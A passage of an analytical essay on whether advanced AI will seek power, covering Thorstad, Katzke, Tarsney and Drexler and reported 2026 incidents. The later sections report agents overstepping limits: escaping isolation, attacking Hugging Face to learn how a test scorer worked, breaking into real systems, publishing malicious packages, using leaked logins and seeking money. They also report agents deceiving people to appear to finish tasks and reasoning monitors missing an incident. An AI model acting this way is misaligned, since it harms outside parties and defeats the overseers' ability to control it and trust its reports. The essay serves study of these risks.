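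- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. This is a serious problem for Katzke's argument, because AI systems that pick up human ambitions from human data may pick up human scruples too. To show that an agent would pursue its goals catastrophically, one has to show that it would care far too little about disempowering humanity, or care so much about something else that it would do so anyway. Ordinary misalignment isn't enough, since a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but has no reason to take over the world.

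Thorstad also criticises attempts to prove mathematically that agents will seek power. Turner and colleagues (2021) studied simple environments in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. They showed that, for most ways of distributing the rewards among the states, keeping more options open tends to be best. Because an agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, they inferred that agents would tend to resist shutdown. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same theorem, most agents would go there, so the danger would be easy to fix. If a sensible agent would instead see all those states as much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict what it will do.

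Thorstad also objects that we can infer little about a trained agent from what holds under "most ways of distributing the rewards". For example, he values helping an old lady across the street far above robbing her. One can swap those values on paper, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have grown up with the swapped ones. He and Katzke agree that an agent's goals depend on how it was formed, but they disagree about whether that makes power-seeking more or less likely.

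Thorstad's evidence that training helps is thin. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said it would not and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise the moral problem, but not what a far more capable agent would do in practice.

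Thorstad also demands more than is needed to show a serious risk. Catastrophic goal pursuit is a claim about a wide range of agents, whereas Carlsmith's argument requires only that some of the systems in use seek power. Similarly, most people with human goals don't rob banks, but some do. Thorstad's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that catastrophe is the default than against the claim that it is likely enough to worry about. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give convergence a smaller role, as one of several challenges to the hope that people will align AI with human values.

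### Moral truth and motivation

Katzke says the orthogonality thesis requires normative antirealism, which he describes as the view that there are no truths about what one ought to do that reason could discover. He argues that if there were such truths, reasoning would lead a superintelligent agent towards certain goals.

This needs the further premise that anyone who recognises a moral truth will be moved by it. Many philosophers who believe in moral truths reject that premise. They think a person, or a superintelligence, could know that cruelty is wrong and not care. In the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, the author and a critic agreed that an egoist might want to stay an egoist even if moral realism is true. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) states the orthogonality thesis in a way that allows for this. In that version,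 being very good at working out means to ends doesn't guarantee that a system will have any particular final goal, including the objective moral good.

Katzke would be right if "superintelligent" meant "responsive to every good reason, including moral ones", but the thesis concerns a narrower kind of intelligence. Even an agent drawn to the right goals could find power useful for achieving them, so moral realism might make power-seeking less harmful but would not rule it out.

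### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney defends part of the convergence thesis against Gallow and Thorstad. Thorstad had already made much of his case in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Like Gallow, Tarsney gives his agents random goals, but he assumes less than Gallow about how the goals vary. He describes a situation by the set of lotteries the agent could bring about from it, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. A larger set means more power. He then defines three strengths of convergence for a choice between two situations. Under weak convergence, the agent is at least as likely to choose the situation with more power as the one with less. Under strict convergence, it is more likely to choose the situation with more power, and under absolute convergence, it does so with probability 1.

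The strength depends on what makes one set larger than another. Some of Tarsney's definitions ignore which outcomes the agent controls. Under these definitions, for example, a choice of beer, wine or cider counts as offering everything that a choice of tea or coffee does, and more, even though it includes neither tea nor coffee.

| Situation A gives more power than B if | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|
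| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others | Strict |
| A extends B's lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| A offers all that B does and more, ignoring which outcomes they are | Weak |
| A extends B's lotteries in every direction, ignoring which outcomes they are | Strict |

Survival roughly meets the first definition, because a living agent can do nothing, just like a dead one, but also has other options. Gallow's Sia is an exception because she may value being dead differently from being alive and idle, so for her, surviving does not include everything that dying would offer. Tarsney acknowledges that his treatment of survival is idealised. He says the same about money and computing power, which extend an agent's options in every direction only if they help with every possible goal.

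Real choices usually open some options and close others, so these definitions often fail to rank them. Tarsney proves that no definition can rank every pair of situations and still predict what random agents will tend to choose. In an example with ten possible outcomes, one situation lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving equal chances of the rest. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving about 8% for each of the others. An agent that likes every outcome except one will prefer the first situation, where it is certain to get an outcome it likes, over the second, where its chance is about 92%. An agent that likes only one outcome will prefer the second, where its chance is 25% instead of 11%. Nobody can predict which situation an agent would choose without knowing how many of the outcomes it likes.

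Whether an agent will seek power is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Whatever the agent's goals, no situation is better than having absolute power, and almost absolute power is almost as attractive. An agent might still not seek it if it expected to do very well anyway, or if the downsides of trying were too great. Tarsney thinks convergence would be much less predictive in a world like today's, where many actors compete and seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

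An agent can gain power without taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings by speaking up, so each has absolute power over the order. But if people and AI systems want different things and neither will give way, one side gains power at least partly by reducing the other's.

Katzke assumes agents with all-round superiority, which would be the most likely to have near-absolute power within reach. The risk of failure would deter them less than it deters a would-be billionaire. They could still have scruples, or be messy agents that don't act on their incentives. Tarsney's random agents are as likely to be attracted to power-seeking for its own sake as to be averse to it, but developers can try to train that aversion into their systems. Tarsney does not claim to know how hard this will be, but says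 that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

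## Whether advanced AI will be agents or tools, and the four scenarios

Incentives to seek power matter only if people build systems that can respond to them. Gallow asks why a superintelligence that plays chess, writes emails and directs air traffic would have to want anything. Katzke finds the question somewhat confused. On his account, even a chess program is a minimal agent, because the way it scores board positions works as a desire to win. He thinks it is still an open question whether the superintelligence would be a single system with a broader desire covering all its tasks, such as to be a competent assistant, or a collection of smaller systems, each with a desire as narrow as the chess program's.

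### Superintelligence as a collection of services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) is the best-known case for thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services rather than a single agent, a model he calls Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). In this model, people create AI systems through research and development and use them to perform tasks. Research and development is itself a set of tasks, so AI can gradually take it over, and a society with that ability could produce a new service whenever it needed one. In slides for a January 2019 talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler concludes that automated service development is itself general intelligence. The services can include agents, but nobody has to build one agent that does everything.

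Drexler gives the example of a superhuman translator. It would need broad knowledge of the world, including law for contracts and politics for treaties, but its task would end once it had turned one text into another. Knowing how governments fall might help it choose the right word in a treaty, but would give it no reason to bring a government down. Drexler sees little to gain from modelling such a system as an agent that cares about the future state of the world, even though it knows a great deal.

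Drexler also draws a reassuring conclusion from the orthogonality thesis, which people usually cite as a reason for worry. He argues that a superintelligent system can have a small goal that survival and extra resources would not help it achieve. He holds that essentially all practical tasks are, or can be, bounded in scope and duration.

This is more plausible for translation than for running a company or defending a country. People can divide those jobs into bounded pieces, such as a budget or a report on a rival, but someone has to choose the pieces and fit them together. People who do this may become the slowest part of the process, while an AI system that does it has the kind of long-range job Drexler wanted to avoid.

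### The pressure to build agents

Katzke replies that Drexler has shown only that people could build TAI without dangerous agents. It doesn't follow that they will, or that a set of services would work as well. A single agent may be an easier way to automate some tasks of great economic or political value. If the first developer to succeed would gain a large advantage, developers may take the easier and riskier route. For example, one company might spend two years connecting a hundred services while its rival spends one year training an agent to do the whole job. The cautious company could lose its market even if both would have preferred a world without such agents. Katzke adds that AI companies may build agents anyway, and that a system past his point of critical rationality would make itself a more capable agent without anyone's help.

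He offers these pressures as possibilities and gives no evidence of their strength. They also count against only part of Drexler's position. In his slides, Drexler calls the services framework "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", so he was recommending a way to build AI as well as describing where AI was going. His recommendation may still be good even if the market turns to agents and his description proves wrong.

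### Four scenarios

Katzke regards the likely form of TAI as an empirical question, so his two-by-two grid offers a strategy for each case:

| | Power-seeking by default | Power-seeking not by default |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency by default** | Don't build TAI | AIs as collaborators |
| **Agency not by default** | Don't build agents | AIs as tools |

In the "Don't build TAI" scenario, superhuman performance at some tasks requires agency. Superintelligent agents are likely to have goals that power would help them achieve, and they are rational and complex enough to seek it. Katzke concludes that existential catastrophe is the default outcome in this scenario, so people should avoid building TAI.

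In the "Don't build agents" scenario, TAI naturally takes the form of services and developers have no extra incentive to build agents, but a superintelligent agent would probably seek power if anyone built one. Katzke worries about the unilateralist's curse, in which many parties can each take a dangerous step alone, so one party's bad judgement is enough for it to happen. To illustrate with invented numbers, if twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of building such an agent, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Katzke therefore advises using superintelligent services to develop defences against agents as quickly as possible.

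The defences might undermine the scenario's assumption that nobody has an incentive to build agents. If a hostile agent acts within seconds while the defenders wait for a person to approve each step, the defenders will be tempted to let their own systems act alone. The unilateralist's curse is also a bigger problem for "Don't build TAI", although Katzke doesn't raise it there. In that scenario, agents are dangerous but also the best way to do valuable work, so more developers will want to build them. Telling everyone to refrain can work only if someone can monitor developers and enforce the restriction.

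In the "AIs as collaborators" scenario, TAI consists of agents that don't seek power by default, and other threats take precedence. Katzke adds that if agency is related to moral status, people may have to treat AI agents as peers. That condition is doubtful, because on his own account companies and states can be agents, and few people think a company can be wronged in the way a person can. An argument for the moral status of AI systems would need more than agency, such as a capacity for experience.

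In the "AIs as tools" scenario, Drexler is broadly right and TAI is neither agentic nor power-seeking. The main dangers come from other sources, such as people misusing the technology.

### What counts as a default

Katzke doesn't define "by default", which can mean at least two things: what training tends to produce, or what the market rewards. A model trained to predict text might have no lasting goals of its own, but a company can place it in a loop that supplies a goal, lets the model act and feeds back the results. If customers pay more for this, agents become the norm even though training alone didn't produce them. Katzke's description of "Don't build agents" includes both meanings, since he says services are the most natural way to develop TAI and that there are no extra incentives to build agents. The two causes need different remedies, because researchers can change a training method,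 but a market that favours agents might need liability rules, licences or an agreement between competitors.

The phrase is just as unclear for power-seeking. It could describe agents whose developers took no precautions, or every precaution they reasonably could. If agents seek power only when no precautions are taken, the obvious response is to take some, and "Don't build TAI" is far too drastic. The advice makes sense if precautions would fail or wouldn't be ready in time. Alignment research aims to change the default, but the grid leaves it out. Katzke and his colleagues partly fixed this in their later comparison of governance strategies, which includes the difficulty of alignment as a variable.

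### Catastrophe without agency

The label "tools" makes the last scenario sound safer than it is. In Carlsmith's argument, the dangerous system has advanced abilities, makes plans and understands power. People already make plans and understand power, so they could use AI only for the advanced abilities.

Suppose a small group inside a government controls an AI system that is superb at hacking and persuasion but has no aims of its own. The group chooses the targets, decides when to act and hides the operation. If the group gains permanent control over everyone else, that is also an existential catastrophe. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a small-scale example of software carrying out a strategy devised by people.

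The group and its software may together form an agent, in which case Carlsmith's argument already covers them, but the remedies are different. Conspirators have to recruit, communicate and keep their access to the system, which gives police, auditors and colleagues a chance to notice them. A person can also direct only so many systems at once. However, this kind of catastrophe requires less of the AI, so it could become possible sooner.

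Misuse is already common, though at a level far below an existential threat. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people tried to use its Claude models for hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse, among other things. These attempts show that there is demand for misuse. They also show that misuse isn't limited to a world where AI systems are tools, since Claude can work as an agent. Katzke's grid sorts systems by their own tendencies, so misuse belongs in every cell.

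### The agents of 2026

Agency has become the default in the AI market. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) described the leading companies as increasingly focused on agents that could plan and act across almost all human tasks. Anthropic now sells Claude Code, a coding agent with a mode for working under less supervision. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents were also doing significant engineering work at AI companies. Where progress was easy to check, they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks.

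Drexler's picture still partly holds, since most of this work consists of tasks that a person sets and that have an end. But METR's findings suggest that a bounded task does not reliably keep an agent's behaviour within bounds. Faced with hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. Still, outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust.

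Two more serious sets of incidents soon came to light.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents cybersecurity exercises. Each agent had to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. This was impossible in an estimated 30–40% of the programs. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

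After six days at OpenAI, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on the agents' motives in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text without doing the exercise, but they believed an automated scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating. Most attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the text they already had.

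The investigators used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

They didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

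The agents sought power, in a broad sense, when they gained access and credentials that nobody meant them to have. They did so because these were useful, much as instrumental convergence predicts, but they wanted them to pass a test. Some even agreed to experiments likely to end their own runs because the results would help the others, which doesn't fit well with the idea that each agent would try to survive. That idea might fit the group better. The agents had a shared record, coordinators, divided work and rules for vetoing one another's plans, although they sometimes ignored the rules. Because they had much of what makes a company an agent, the group came closer to being a single agent than its developers intended.

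The agents also had scruples but applied them unevenly. When one asked the others whether it could email a real researcher for access to data, another vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first complied. But agents generally continued the attack after noting that it was outside their task. One reasoned that the task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part in the attack. None tried to alert a human. This gives some support to Thorstad's suggestion that AI systems may acquire human scruples, but little reason to rely on those scruples.

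The inquiry lacks the evidence that would be most useful. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same time on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs. As a result, nobody saw what they would have done with their access once they no longer needed it for the test. The investigators also did not examine whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

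### Claude's break-ins

The second inquiry, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), examined four cases in which Anthropic's own Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In July, Anthropic had called the first three cases closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September after finding that the models tended to dismiss good evidence that the systems were real.

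In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. It then used a login leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Along the way, it looked for money to pay for a phone number it needed. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it did not have permission.

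Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a willingness to continue a task even when that could cause harm. It found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no coordination between models and no attempts to evade oversight. Anthropic is judging its own products, though it has given METR access for an independent inquiry. The facts it reports fit its judgement. A model that looks for money to buy a phone number is seeking resources, but only as a step in the exercise.

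Both inquiries therefore provide more evidence of recklessness in pursuit of a task than of a drive for lasting power. This places current models in the top row of Katzke's grid, somewhere between its two columns, but it is weak evidence about which column TAI would occupy. METR found in early 2026 that agents were much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries than at engineering. An agent that can't plan a successful bid for power may avoid one for that reason alone, and Katzke's scenarios concern systems without such weaknesses.

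The incidents also give little reason to think that small goals make an agent safe. Drexler's translator has a bounded goal and a bounded way of pursuing it, since it reads one text and produces another. The agents in these exercises had the equally limited goal of passing a test, but that goal gave them reason to acquire credentials, money and help, and they had days to work and a wide choice of methods. To make such an agent safe, developers have to limit its means as well as its goal.

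They may also be able to change its tendencies, a possibility that "Don't build TAI" leaves out. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which may explain part of the improvement. But 30% is still high, and the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was simulated. Anthropic's checks before release also had not revealed how serious the problem was.

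### Building non-agents on purpose

Bengio and colleagues want developers to turn away from agents. Their alternative, "Scientist AI", would explain the world from observations without taking actions to please people or pursue ideals. It could help human researchers, including those who work on AI safety, and act as a guardrail by checking the actions of agents that other developers build despite the risks. The proposal adapts Drexler's recommendation to a market that has since moved towards agents, and the guardrail resembles the defences that Katzke recommends in "Don't build agents".

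A guardrail of this kind would need to assess the facts independently. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they too accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. A system built to explain evidence, with no task to finish, might be less likely to accept such a claim.

Katzke's reply to Drexler also applies here, since a safe design doesn't remove the reasons to build a riskier one. A non-agentic system could also be easy to turn into an agent. A user could ask it which action would best achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. If a short program repeated this cycle, the system and the program together would behave much like an agent. Developers would have to control how people use the system as well as how it's trained.

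Boddy and Joseph propose a compromise for developers who will not give up agents. Developers would adjust a model's internal activity to raise or lower separate aspects of its agency, and regulators would set limits for each use. For example, an agent in critical infrastructure might persist with its goal but have little freedom to act without supervision. Insurers could charge more for agents with greater agency, which would give companies a financial reason to limit it. But persistence was part of the problem in the July attack, where the agents kept looking for a way to pass after concluding that the exercise was impossible.
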